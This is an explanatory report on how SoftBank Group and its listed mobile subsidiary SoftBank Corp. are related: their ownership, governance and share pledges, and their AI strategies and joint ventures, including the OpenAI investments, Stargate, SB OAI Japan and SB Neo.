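# SoftBank Corp. and SoftBank Group: their corporate relationship and AI strategies

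## Ownership, names and control

Two companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange are called SoftBank. SoftBank Group Corp. ("the parent", stock code 9984) is an investment holding company that Masayoshi Son founded in 1981 and still runs as chairman and chief executive. SoftBank Corp. ("the carrier", stock code 9434) is a Japanese mobile phone operator whose president and chief executive is Junichi Miyakawa. The parent controls the carrier with about 40% of its votes. Their AI projects are easy to confuse because both companies have made AI central to their plans, work with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and own some AI ventures jointly.

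Their businesses have little in common. SoftBank Group (2025) gave the parent's main business as "pure holding company" and its staff as 274 people, compared with 67,229 across all the companies in its accounts. The parent holds stakes in the chip designer Arm, OpenAI, the carrier SoftBank Corp. and the Vision Funds, which invest in technology companies. SoftBank Corp. sells mobile service, handsets, broadband and business IT in Japan. Its subsidiaries include LY Corporation, which runs Yahoo! JAPAN and the messaging app LINE, and the payments company PayPay.

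| | The parent | The carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | SoftBank Group Corp. | SoftBank Corp. |
| Name before July 2015 | SoftBank Corp. | SoftBank Mobile Corp. |
| Tokyo stock code | 9984 | 9434 |
| Chief executive | Masayoshi Son | Junichi Miyakawa |
| Business | Investment holding company | Telecommunications and IT in Japan |
| Largest shareholder | Son, 29.68% (March 2025) | The parent, 40.06% of votes (June 2026) |

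### One name, two owners

SoftBank Corp. was the parent company's name until July 2015, when the parent became SoftBank Group Corp. and its mobile subsidiary, SoftBank Mobile, became SoftBank Corp. In articles and contracts from before that date, "SoftBank Corp." therefore refers to the parent. For example, the "SoftBank Corp." that bought the American operator Sprint in 2013 is today's SoftBank Group Corp. Stock codes are a safer guide than names. The parent has kept the code 9984 throughout, and the mobile subsidiary had no listed shares until December 2018, so any earlier "SoftBank" share price is the parent's.

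The companies' names can also be confusing in current documents. In its 2026 annual report, SoftBank Group (2026) calls the carrier "SoftBank" and the parent "SBG", and uses "the Company" for the parent and its subsidiaries together. In its own filings, the carrier calls itself "the Company". In joint releases, the two often use "the SoftBank Group" to mean both companies. SoftBank Group gave this definition in brackets in November 2025, when the two companies and OpenAI launched their Japanese joint venture, SB OAI Japan.

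### From full ownership to 40%

SoftBank Group owned all of SoftBank Corp. before the carrier's 2018 listing. *Listing the telecom subsidiary and raising ¥2.6 trillion for the parent (2018)*, an entry in The Shashi, an online collection of Japanese company histories, presents the listing as a choice between keeping a domestic phone company with little growth left and turning it into money for the next investment. The parent sold roughly 40% of the shares and raised about ¥2.6 trillion, which paid for its change into an investment company. The shares fell below the offering price on their first day, which the entry attributes to investors' caution about a stock that offered a high dividend but not much growth.

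Further share sales in 2020 reduced the parent's stake from a majority to a little over 40%, where it has remained. Its share of the votes was 40.26% in June 2025 and 40.06% a year later, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, etc* (2026), the carrier's yearly statement about its relations with the parent. The parent holds all of these shares through SoftBank Group Japan Corporation, a wholly owned Tokyo holding company, so the carrier's list of shareholders names that company rather than the parent.

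SoftBank Group treats SoftBank Corp. as a consolidated subsidiary even though it holds less than half the votes, the usual basis for consolidation being a majority. All of SoftBank Corp.'s revenue and profit go into SoftBank Group's accounts, and the part of the profit that belongs to other shareholders is deducted at the end. Under the international accounting standards that SoftBank Group follows, an investor controls a company if its returns from that company vary and it has the power to affect them. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) bases its finding of "substantial control" on the group's 40.1% of the votes, how widely the remaining votes are scattered, and how shareholders have voted at past general meetings.

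SoftBank Group's 40.06% stake plausibly gives it control of SoftBank Corp. It outvotes all other shareholders combined whenever turnout is below about 80%. SoftBank Corp. (2025) lists the next-largest holders in September 2025 as a trust bank's account with 10.08% and another with 3.43%, with nobody else above 1.4%. To defeat the parent, holders of about two-thirds of the remaining shares would have to vote against it. Japanese law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for mergers and changes to a company's articles, so the parent can block those alone.

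SoftBank Group justifies consolidating A Holdings, the company through which SoftBank Corp. holds LY Corporation, by pointing out that it appoints most of A Holdings' directors, but it does not make this argument for consolidating SoftBank Corp.

Under consolidation, the carrier supplies most of the parent's reported revenue but little of the profit attributable to the parent's shareholders. In the year to March 2026, the carrier and its subsidiaries had sales of ¥7.04 trillion from phones, internet services and payments in Japan, about nine-tenths of the parent's total of ¥7.80 trillion. They earned a profit of ¥727 billion, of which ¥494 billion was attributable to outside shareholders in the carrier or its subsidiaries. That left about ¥233 billion for the parent's shareholders, less than a twentieth of the ¥5.0 trillion attributable to them that year. Most of the rest came from investment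 gains.

### What passes between them

SoftBank Group owns the SoftBank trademark and has licensed it to SoftBank Corp. since March 31, 2018. The license has, in principle, no end date, and it allows SoftBank Corp. to sublicense the trademark.

SoftBank Corp. takes staff on assignment from SoftBank Group and other group companies, and sends some of its own staff to them when there is a business need. To protect its independence, SoftBank Corp. does not allow anyone at line manager level or above to hold a post at another group company at the same time. For staff below that level, the two companies have ended double postings except where they are necessary for SoftBank Corp.'s business.

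Money between the two companies flows mostly from SoftBank Corp. to SoftBank Group, as dividends. SoftBank Corp. plans to pay ¥8.80 per common share for the year to March 2027, according to its *Management Policy and Strategy*. SoftBank Group's 19,148,580,700 shares would bring it about ¥168.5 billion, or a little over $1 billion at the March 2026 exchange rate. That is more than two and a half times the ¥62.9 billion SoftBank Group paid its own shareholders in the year to March 2026. It could use the remainder for interest or investment.

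The parent also borrows against its shares in the carrier through a wholly owned subsidiary. SoftBank Group disclosed that at the end of March 2026 the subsidiary had pledged 13.44 billion shares, 70% of the parent's holding, against long-term loans of about ¥1.2 trillion ($7.5 billion), up from 9.59 billion shares and ¥796 billion a year earlier. The loans are non-recourse, so lenders can take the shares but cannot pursue the parent for any shortfall. If the carrier's share price falls far enough, lenders can demand cash or early repayment, and can sell the pledged shares if the subsidiary does not pay.

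Those pledged shares carry about 28% of the carrier's votes. A forced sale of all of them would leave the parent with about 12% and, almost certainly, without control. Such a sale is an extreme case, but the possibility gives the parent a reason to worry about the carrier's share price that other shareholders do not have. They may accept a lower price for a few years while Miyakawa builds data centres, but the parent also has to consider how its lenders would respond.

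### The case against listed subsidiaries, and the carrier's reply

The usual objection to listing a subsidiary under a listed parent is that the parent can profit from a deal that harms the subsidiary. For example, if SoftBank Corp. overpaid SoftBank Group by ¥100, SoftBank Group would gain ¥100 but bear ¥40 of the loss through its stake of about 40%, leaving it ¥60 ahead. SoftBank Corp.'s other shareholders, who own about 60% of the company, would bear the remaining ¥60 of the loss.

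Dividends do not have this problem because every share receives the same amount. The Shashi gives this as the reason SoftBank Corp. promised at its listing to pay out 85% of profit, so that the parent and ordinary shareholders would share "the same fruit". The entry does not settle whose interests prevail when a parent sells stakes in a business but keeps control of it. It adds that the Tokyo Stock Exchange has in recent years pressed companies to end arrangements in which a parent and its subsidiary are both listed.

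In its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025), SoftBank Corp. argues that its separate listing lets investors choose between a global technology portfolio and a fairly stable Japanese operating company, and that the company makes decisions faster when the market judges it directly. It considers conflicts of interest unlikely because its parent is an investment company "without operating divisions". It takes the same view of its own several listed subsidiaries, including LY Corporation, though it bought out the minority shareholders in one, SB Technology, in 2024.

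The point about operating divisions was stronger when the parent only held shares. In July 2026, SoftBank Corp. and the parent announced SB Neo, an American company that will rent out AI computing (SoftBank Corp., 2026). SoftBank Corp. will own 51% and the parent 49%. SB Neo is to use energy and AI infrastructure that the parent is already developing in the United States. If SB Neo pays for that infrastructure, the parent and SoftBank Corp.'s other shareholders will have conflicting interests in the price.

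### The board and its unused meeting

The carrier's main safeguard is its board. In March 2026 it had 11 directors, six of them independent by the stock exchange's standards. Only one director, Son, also held a post at the parent. At the general meeting of June 23, 2026, shareholders elected seven independent directors to a board that now has 13 members, which lowered the independent share from 54.5% to 53.8%. Outside the board, the parent's chief accounting officer, Kazuko Kimiwada, is one of the people who audit the carrier's directors.

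SoftBank Corp. concludes from this majority that it can make "its own independent management decisions". It adds that the independent directors attended over 90% of board meetings on average and include lawyers, accountants and working executives. Board candidates go through a nominating committee, which in mid-2025 consisted of Miyakawa and four independent members, with an independent chair. These facts give the company's claim some support, but every director must be re-elected each year at a general meeting where the parent has by far the largest vote.

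The board's time is also limited. In the year to March 2025, the board and its strategy sessions dealt with 108 items in 683 minutes, a little over six minutes each. Managers also gave outside directors and auditors 2,435 minutes of briefings beforehand to prepare them, but this meant that the directors spent most of their time on the company's business hearing management explain its own proposals.

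SoftBank Corp. once had a Special Committee, made up only of external directors, to deal with conflicts with its parent, SoftBank Group. It abolished the committee in June 2024, reasoning that a board with an independent majority could do the same work. Naomi Koshi, a lawyer and external director, thought the external directors still needed a separate forum and proposed keeping one. The company set up the Independent External Directors' Meeting, which is supposed to review sensitive dealings with the parent before the board votes. In her interview for the 2025 report, Koshi cited OpenAI as a case that requires care. She said the parent brings SoftBank Corp. opportunities such as that partnership, but directors have to negotiate terms from SoftBank Corp.'s side and weigh risk against return in a field without settled business models.

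The Meeting did not convene in the year to March 2026, when SB OAI Japan began. SoftBank Corp. acknowledged in its *Matters Concerning Controlling Shareholder, etc* (2025) that the Meeting had not convened the year before either. It therefore reviewed nothing from its creation in June 2024 until the end of March 2026, a period that also includes the board's January 2025 resolution on "Cristal intelligence", the business AI service central to the venture.

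Neither of SoftBank Corp.'s yearly statements, for 2025 and 2026, mentions SB OAI Japan, so they do not show whether the venture counted as a transaction that needed review. In 2025 the company described the Meeting as being for "particularly important" transactions with the parent's side. In 2026 it described the Meeting as being for transactions that might create a conflict of interest between the controlling shareholder and minority shareholders and that were also "deemed to require prior review", but did not explain who decides this. For both years it reported no significant matters to disclose about transactions with the parent.

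The separate review that Koshi had asked for did not take place, and several explanations are possible. The carrier may have seen SB OAI Japan as a deal with OpenAI in which it and its parent were on the same side. It may have classed the venture as a deal with the parent but judged the terms harmless. Or it may have thought a decision by the full board, with its six independent members, was enough. The January 2025 resolution shows that the board did vote on the AI service, and the carrier lists that vote under AI strategy.

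SB Neo is harder to explain in the same way because SoftBank Corp.'s parent, SoftBank Group, is the only other shareholder. The July 2026 announcement does not mention a review by the independent directors, though one may have taken place. The venture falls in the fiscal year ending March 2027. If SoftBank Corp. follows its usual timetable, it will report in June 2027 whether the Meeting met that year.

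## The parent's AI strategy: superintelligence, OpenAI, Arm and Stargate

SoftBank Group invests in the expectation that artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans, will arrive. Masayoshi Son wants the group to control as much as it can of what ASI would need. By October 2026, the group had invested about $65 billion in OpenAI. It also controls three chip designers and a company that builds data centres in the United States.

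### Son's forecasts

At the shareholder meeting in June 2025, Son said he wanted SoftBank Group to become the biggest "platform provider" for ASI within ten years. He compared this goal to the position of today's dominant technology platforms, in markets where the winner takes nearly everything. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) reports that he has also described ASI as exceeding human abilities by a factor of 10,000. Both statements are hard to check, because the ten years are a target for the company rather than a date for ASI, and no accepted test gives a definite meaning to 10,000 times human intelligence.

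*CEO Message* (Son, 2026), a letter dated June 24, omits the number given a year earlier. It describes an era "when AI will far surpass human intelligence" and adds that ASI must be "guided by wisdom" and work in harmony with human reason and morality. As a student, Son planned to hand over his business in his 60s, but at 68 he has given himself another 10 or 15 years, with "bringing ASI to life" as the task for his 70s. This gives a rough date for ASI, since his 70s run from 2027 to 2037.

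Son presented the same plan at that day's shareholder meeting. Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* reports that he named four areas for investment: AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics. In his letter, he compares them to the four corners of an Othello board, where a piece can never be flipped. Seo (2026) reports that he also announced plans to mass-produce robots and was considering an investment in Tokyo Electric Power, Japan's largest utility. In a setback for the robotics plan, SoftBank Group said in November 2026 that China had blocked its $5.4 billion purchase of ABB Robotics, a maker of industrial robots, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026).

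On July 14, 2026, Son described his vision of AI 15 years from now and forecast that 20% of GDP would be AI-related, according to the Japanese mobile news site ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」、SoftBank Worldで15年後のAIビジョンを語る* (2026). That figure may be too low if "AI-related" covers every factory that runs on AI software, but it would be an enormous share if the term covers only sales of chips, models and computing.

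### Dangers and doubts

Son's letter is mostly about benefits, such as tutors for students, support for patients and robots for dangerous work. He does not believe ASI will replace humans, and he says a good outcome depends on people using it "in the right way". He was more specific about one danger, unequal access, when he told TIME that access to superintelligence should be "almost like a human right". He said that in 30 years a village or country without it would be "dramatically left out" (Sen, 2026, *Masayoshi Son Says AI Access Should Be 'Human Right'*).

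The letter does not explain how developers would make ASI wise, or what people could do if a system turned out to be unwise. A dangerous superintelligence would not fully count as ASI under Son's definition, but defining ASI this way does not prevent developers from building a dangerous system.

Sceptics question the timetable and the money. The Taiwanese news report *軟銀擴大AI布局 瞄準下一代數位基礎設施與社會應用* (吳, 2026) points out that there is no generally accepted date for ASI, so claims that it is imminent are industry forecasts, not facts. Son denies that AI is a bubble. He argues that people also asked whether the early internet was a bubble, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft went on to grow enormously. This is weak evidence because Son chose his examples after the winners were known, and a technology can change the world even if most people who bought shares at the peak lose money.

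Alex Clavel, who runs the Vision Funds for the parent, shares Son's confidence. In *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, Clavel (2026) writes that ASI "is quickly becoming a reality" and reports that venture capital for AI reached $211 billion in 2025, up 85% in a year and more than half of all venture capital worldwide. Either a technological revolution or a bubble would likely produce such figures.

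### Whether the carrier talks about ASI

Son made his GDP forecast at SoftBank World, an event the carrier holds for its business customers. He runs the parent and also sits on the carrier's board, so his speech there is weak evidence of what the carrier's own managers think.

A lecture series on AI and management, held at the University of Tokyo from January to March 2026, is more useful. One lecturer, Orihara (折原大樹), a manager in SoftBank's next-generation service infrastructure division, described a path from artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds humans at many kinds of mental work, to ASI. He suggested that ASI might help to predict disasters and study new viruses, and might even lead to telepathy and an average lifespan of 200 years. 吳 comments that the last two ideas lack an adequate scientific basis.

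Orihara almost certainly works for the carrier, although the Taiwanese report calls his company "SoftBank Group". His title fits an operating business rather than a holding company, and he talked about how a telecommunications company could expand into AI infrastructure and services.

Junichi Miyakawa's examples are closer to the present. When he presented the carrier's results in August 2026, he described a retail partnership to which the carrier will supply demand forecasting, AI security and delivery robots (SoftBank Corp., 2026). Some of the carrier's staff publicly share Son's vision of ASI, but the business Miyakawa described would make sense without it.

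### What the parent owns

| Holding | Owner on the parent's side | Size of stake | Carrier's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | About 13% (October 2026) | Partner in SB OAI Japan, which sells OpenAI-based services |
| Arm | The parent | About 90% (June 2026) | Not an owner |
| Ampere | The parent | Bought outright | Not an owner |
| Graphcore | The parent | Bought outright | Not an owner |
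| SB Energy | The parent | Controlling stake | Not an owner; SB Neo will use the parent's US power and sites |
| Stargate | Varies by site | No single stake | Not a founding partner |

The parent holds its OpenAI shares through Vision Fund 2, an investment fund it manages. SoftBank Group names the fund as a shareholder of OpenAI Group PBC, the company created in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. By the end of that year the fund had invested $34.6 billion for about 11%, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). In February 2026 the parent promised another $30 billion in three equal instalments, due in April, July and October. *ソフトバンクGが7680億円の大赤字 AIに巨額投資の孫正義氏だがアメリカでデータセンター建設に逆風* (佐藤, 2026) confirms that the parent made the last payment, which brought the total to $64.6 billion and the stake to about 13%. The 2026 payments almost doubled the investment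 but added only about two percentage points to the stake, which suggests that the parent paid much more per share.

OpenAI has also become important to the parent's reported profit. In May 2026, the parent announced a quarterly profit of ¥1.83 trillion, thanks to a rise in OpenAI's estimated value. Such gains remain on paper until the parent sells shares. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) described this as a growing reliance on a company that faces more competition from Anthropic and Google.

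Arm is worth more to the parent than OpenAI. SoftBank Group bought the British company in 2016 for about ¥3.3 trillion. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that at the June 2026 shareholder meeting the group valued all of Arm at ¥61 trillion and its own holding at ¥55 trillion, which implies a stake of about 90%. Arm mainly licenses designs for CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors, and in 2026 it began selling its own chips. Son expects CPUs to matter more as AI systems move from answering questions to carrying out long tasks, because those tasks involve more than the parallel arithmetic that graphics chips do well.

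Ampere and Graphcore are smaller additions. The parent acquired Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, in July 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it would buy Ampere, which designs CPUs for AI computing on Arm's technology, for $6.5 billion. SoftBank Group's *Group Companies* (2026) lists both among the parent's major companies. In its accounts the parent puts them with Arm in the AI Computing segment, separate from the "SoftBank" segment, which is the carrier.

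SoftBank Group's *SB Energy Announces Public Filing of Registration Statement* (2026) describes SB Energy, an American developer of power plants and data centres, as a subsidiary of the parent. The parent's list of companies does not include that name, but it does include Energy Global, LP, a subsidiary that builds solar plants and data centres and appears to be the same business. SB Energy's outside investors include OpenAI, the investment manager Ares and, under a 2026 agreement, the chipmaker Nvidia.

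### Stargate after two years

In January 2025 OpenAI, the parent, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion over four years in American AI infrastructure. The parent took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*.

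This division of work no longer applies at every site. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Milam County, Texas, the parent's subsidiary SB Energy is to build and operate a 1.2-gigawatt data centre for OpenAI, though its role as operator may not extend beyond the building. OpenAI (2026) describes that partnership as "part of Stargate". Stargate is now better understood as a name for several projects with different owners than as one company in which the parent has a stake.

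In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported that the programme faced serious risks 18 months after its announcement at the White House, and that its organisers still had to show they could turn the plan into working infrastructure. The New Mexico site was still under construction that September, and its power supply then ran late. In October, GenK's *Siêu dự án trí tuệ nhân tạo Stargate* (2026) reported that Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond a company's control excuse it from an obligation.

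### The Ohio data centre

The parent's largest American project is in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy plans a 10-gigawatt data centre on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant owned by the US government. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) put the cost of the gas-fired power alone at about $33 billion. According to Bloomberg, 10 gigawatts would supply roughly 7.5 million homes.

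SB Energy will build, own and operate the site, the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment and will provide credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to cover the rest, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

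OpenAI is the tenant of the Ohio project, but Son's June 2026 letter describes the project as a public-private partnership and does not mention Stargate.

SB Energy is young for a project of this size. According to Latitude Media (2026), it began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI infrastructure only in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it lost $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 on sales of $139 million, nearly all from energy projects, and reported a $430 billion backlog of future business. It filed publicly on September 1 to list its shares on Nasdaq, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports that it may wait until December or the following year.

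OpenAI is both an investor in SB Energy and its customer. The parent and OpenAI each agreed in January 2026 to invest $500 million in SB Energy. SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms, in return for OpenAI becoming the main tenant in Milam County. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* reports that the warrants were worth $5.5 billion in June 2026, and that SB Energy treats their cost as a discount on OpenAI's rent.

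The parent therefore depends on OpenAI in two ways. If OpenAI's business weakened, the parent's shares in it would lose value, and SB Energy might also have trouble collecting rent on buildings designed for OpenAI. Nvidia's credit support reduces the rent risk in Ohio but does not protect the value of the shares.

### Borrowing to invest

On September 24, 2026, SoftBank Group announced bonds worth about ¥1.76 trillion, its largest simultaneous bond offering to date. They included $10 billion and €1 billion of bonds sold to institutions outside Japan. Most of the money was for the final OpenAI instalment, due a week later.

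In March, the parent had already arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, which is short-term credit that a borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. News On Japan reports that the bonds allowed it to cancel $10 billion of that credit before using it. This gave the parent more time to repay, but it still financed the instalment with debt and must pay the interest in cash whether or not OpenAI's value rises.

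SoftBank Group argues that it can afford this. At the June shareholder meeting, it put its debt at about 10% to 11% of its assets. Its net asset value (the value of its holdings minus its net debt) was ¥74 trillion, and Son aims to raise that to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042. But these figures move quickly with share prices, above all Arm's. By early August, net asset value had fallen by more than a fifth in about six weeks, to about ¥58.3 trillion, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). A fall in asset values also raises the ratio of debt to assets, even if the debt stays the same.

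### The November 2026 loss

On November 10, SoftBank Group reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion ($7.0 billion) for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit. A profit of ¥347.3 billion in the previous quarter reduced the parent's half-year loss to ¥768.0 billion.

The half-year figure included a loss of ¥597.2 billion on equipment for generating electricity in the United States. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) gives the parent's breakdown:

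- ¥457.0 billion in advances that suppliers will not refund, which the parent had paid to reserve equipment and manufacturing capacity.
- ¥140.2 billion for changing and settling contracts.

By the end of September the parent had paid ¥1.5 trillion under these arrangements, so the lost advances were about 30% of that. It may receive up to $2.1 billion in rebates over ten years, but only if it buys more equipment and meets other conditions. It could not value the rebate rights and did not record them as assets.

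According to EconoTimes's summary of the parent's report, the equipment was for American AI data-centre projects, including PORTS-Pike. The parent does not attribute the loss to Stargate in the report, although OpenAI is the main customer in Ohio.

SoftBank Group said it had changed its plans because of "the evolving requirements of its existing and planned projects". Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said more directly that the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) also relays a Wall Street Journal report that the parent had reserved far more turbines than it could use. These accounts are compatible, because a company that orders early in a shortage will probably order too much, and a later change of plan then makes the surplus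 expensive.

Besides the equipment, the parent cited interest and administrative costs, and some of its investments, including the e-commerce company Coupang, lost value. The parent's shares fell by as much as 11% the next day before partly recovering, and stood at less than half their June peak. Analysts at the bank Macquarie said the parent's holdings across so many parts of the AI industry had made it more sensitive to falling AI shares, but they still expected AI's growth and the parent's balance sheet to support it in the long term.

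American politics may add to the difficulty. Gulf Times reports that many winners of the November midterm elections had promised to restrict new data centres, some through moratoriums on construction. SoftBank Group said it would continue its long-term AI strategy, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers*, but Goto said this was not the time to invest aggressively.

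## The carrier's AI projects and its joint ventures with the parent

On November 9, 2026, the day before the parent reported its loss, the carrier raised its full-year forecast. It had earned a record operating profit of ¥642.1 billion from April to September, up 2.1%, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンク、上半期は増収増益 通期業績予想を上方修正* (2026). The carrier's "Cloud & AI" business brought in ¥255.8 billion in the year to March 2026, less than 4% of total revenue. But the business's revenue was up 37% in the November results, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%* (2026).

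The carrier runs most of its AI projects without the parent. The main exceptions are SB OAI Japan and SB Neo.

### The carrier's own projects

SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the carrier, develops Japanese language models under the name Sarashina. The carrier has kept these models alongside OpenAI's, and said in SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025) that it would use models like OpenAI's for advanced academic tasks and Sarashina mini for narrower jobs such as call-centre enquiries. It also sells Microsoft's and Google's AI services. The AI ethics policy published under the SoftBank name in 2022 also belongs to the carrier.

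Noetra is a new company that develops AI models in Japan for robots and other machines that act on their own. Its core members are the carrier, Sony Group, NEC and Honda, and 44 companies have invested in it, according to ケータイ Watch's *Noetraら、フィジカルAIに向けて国産AI開発を本格始動 ソフトバンクら44社が出資* (2026). The "ソフトバンク" in that headline is the carrier, since the parent's Japanese name is ソフトバンクグループ. Japan's economy ministry will provide about ¥390 billion to Noetra and other organisations in fiscal 2026, and about ¥1 trillion over five years, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

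The carrier is also building two large data centres, one in Sakai, near Osaka, and the other in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido. In Sakai, it decided to buy the land and buildings of a Sharp factory, according to SoftBank Corp. (2025). SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) gives the site's planned power capacity as 140 megawatts. Miyakawa compared Sakai's planned computing capacity to that of 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips and said Tomakomai's would be several times greater. In November 2025 the carrier owned about 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

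On an investor call in August 2026, an analyst assumed that the carrier would lease Sakai's 140 megawatts to Noetra. Osamu Akiyama, the carrier's chief financial officer, would not discuss individual customers, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If the analyst was right, some of the state's money for Noetra could reach the carrier as rent.

The carrier would rather install chips in data centres itself and sell the computing, which is the neocloud model, than collect rent. Landlords who let large cloud companies bring their own chips earn low margins, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026). The carrier's software for the neocloud model, Infrinia AI Cloud OS, lets many customers share a data centre's GPUs and run AI models without managing the machines. The carrier began offering a test version of a cloud service built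 on Infrinia in May 2026 and planned a full launch that October, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *SoftBank to Launch "AI Data Center GPU Cloud"* (2026).

In May 2026 the carrier aimed to double Cloud & AI revenue by the fiscal year ending March 2031, or about 15% growth a year. By August it expected revenue to grow 30% a year until March 2028, reaching about ¥432 billion.

### SB OAI Japan: from custom AI to a packaged service

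On February 3, 2025, OpenAI, the parent, the carrier and Arm announced a business AI service called "Cristal intelligence". It would connect AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to a company's data and systems so that the agents could prepare financial reports or handle customer enquiries. A joint venture, then called SB OpenAI Japan, would sell the service only to major companies in Japan. The carrier planned to use it to automate more than 100 million of its own workflows, according to SoftBank Group (2025).

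The carrier expected to set up the venture within six months and begin selling the service by March 2026, but both dates slipped. The companies launched the venture as SB OAI Japan on November 5, 2025, changed the spelling of the service's name to "Crystal intelligence" and moved the service's release to some time in 2026. On launch day the carrier was still testing an early version internally.

OpenAI owns half of SB OAI Japan. The other half belongs to C Holdings, which is owned 51% by the carrier and 49% by the parent, according to SoftBank Group (2025). The carrier is also the joint venture's first user and plans to pass on what it learns to other customers. It did much the same with the iPhone and iPad, which it gave to all its employees before pitching the idea to businesses.

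The product has changed as well. The 2025 plan emphasised training models further with each customer's data. At the launch, the companies described a package of OpenAI's latest products with help installing them. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI announced Frontier, its platform for building and managing business agents. The next day, SB OAI Japan and the carrier said they would use it for Crystal intelligence. SB OAI Japan will send engineers to work inside customers' organisations and also plans to offer its own groups of agents, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Leveraging OpenAI's Enterprise AI Platform "Frontier"* (2026).

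OpenAI therefore supplies most of the underlying technology, while the Japanese venture contributes integration work and access to customers. In February 2025, the carrier described the venture as working "like a distributor", but with exclusive rights. The rights the companies announced cover Crystal intelligence in Japan, not everything OpenAI sells there.

A more specific product, "Patching as a Service," followed on June 16, 2026. It uses OpenAI's technology to find security weaknesses in a customer's software, then helps the customer plan and carry out repairs. SB OAI Japan provides the technology, and the carrier adds its operating experience.

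The carrier first tried the tool on its own systems, checking the roughly 700, out of about 1,800, whose source code it manages internally. Miyakawa said that the checks found 10,500 vulnerabilities, about 4,000 of them serious enough to need fixing quickly, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *The SoftBank Group and OpenAI Team Up to Safeguard Japan’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That is an average of about 15 per system checked. The carrier did not report how many it had fixed.

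In July the carrier opened the service to 3,000 companies, and by August it had a team of 1,000 people deploying it, according to SoftBank Corp. (2026). Those companies can use the service but are not necessarily paying customers.

It is unclear how much SB OAI Japan has sold, because the carrier did not report the venture's revenue separately in its August 2026 results. The growth of Cloud & AI is a poor substitute, since Yudai Sasaki, a finance manager at the carrier, said on the August investor call that the first-quarter growth came mainly from computing infrastructure. In November 2025, the carrier forecast that the venture would avoid a loss from its first fiscal year, but it could do that with modest sales if its costs were also modest.

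### Who pays the $3 billion

In the February 2025 announcement, the parent also pledged to spend $3 billion a year to deploy OpenAI's products across its group companies. The parent has a staff of only 274, so most of the use would have to come from companies it controls, such as the carrier and Arm.

A week later, investors asked the carrier how much of the bill it would pay. It said it would pay only for what it used and would earn a return linked to the spending, so it had "everything to gain and nothing to lose". The companies were discussing whether the joint venture should receive the money, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2024* (2025). In November 2025, a questioner described the payments as going from the carrier to the parent. The carrier confirmed that it still paid by use but did not correct the description, so it is unclear whether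 it pays the venture directly or reimburses the parent.

The carrier probably pays only a small part of the $3 billion. At the exchange rate it used in February 2025, the full amount was about ¥450 billion, or 43% of its operating profit in the year to March 2026. A new cost of that size would probably have reduced operating profit, which instead rose by 5%.

This arrangement is open to criticism as circular. The parent buys shares in OpenAI, companies it controls buy OpenAI's products, and the extra revenue helps justify a higher value for the parent's stake. OpenAI's sales then partly reflect its investor's wishes, so they are weaker evidence of what independent customers would pay.

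The companies argue that the purchases are useful in themselves. The carrier has said it will not take on costs that exceed the benefits, and OpenAI has promised the group's companies priority access in Japan to its newest models. The carrier also pays by use, so it can cut back if the software does not help.

The spending is small compared with the parent's investment, which counts against the simplest version of the criticism. Even if the group spent the full $3 billion every year, it would take more than 21 years to match the $64.6 billion that the parent has invested in OpenAI. But investors often value a fast-growing company at many times its yearly revenue, so a few billion dollars of sales could support a much larger increase in OpenAI's value. The parent would gain from that increase through its OpenAI shares. The carrier holds no OpenAI shares, so the spending is worthwhile for its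 minority shareholders only if the software or the joint venture earns it back.

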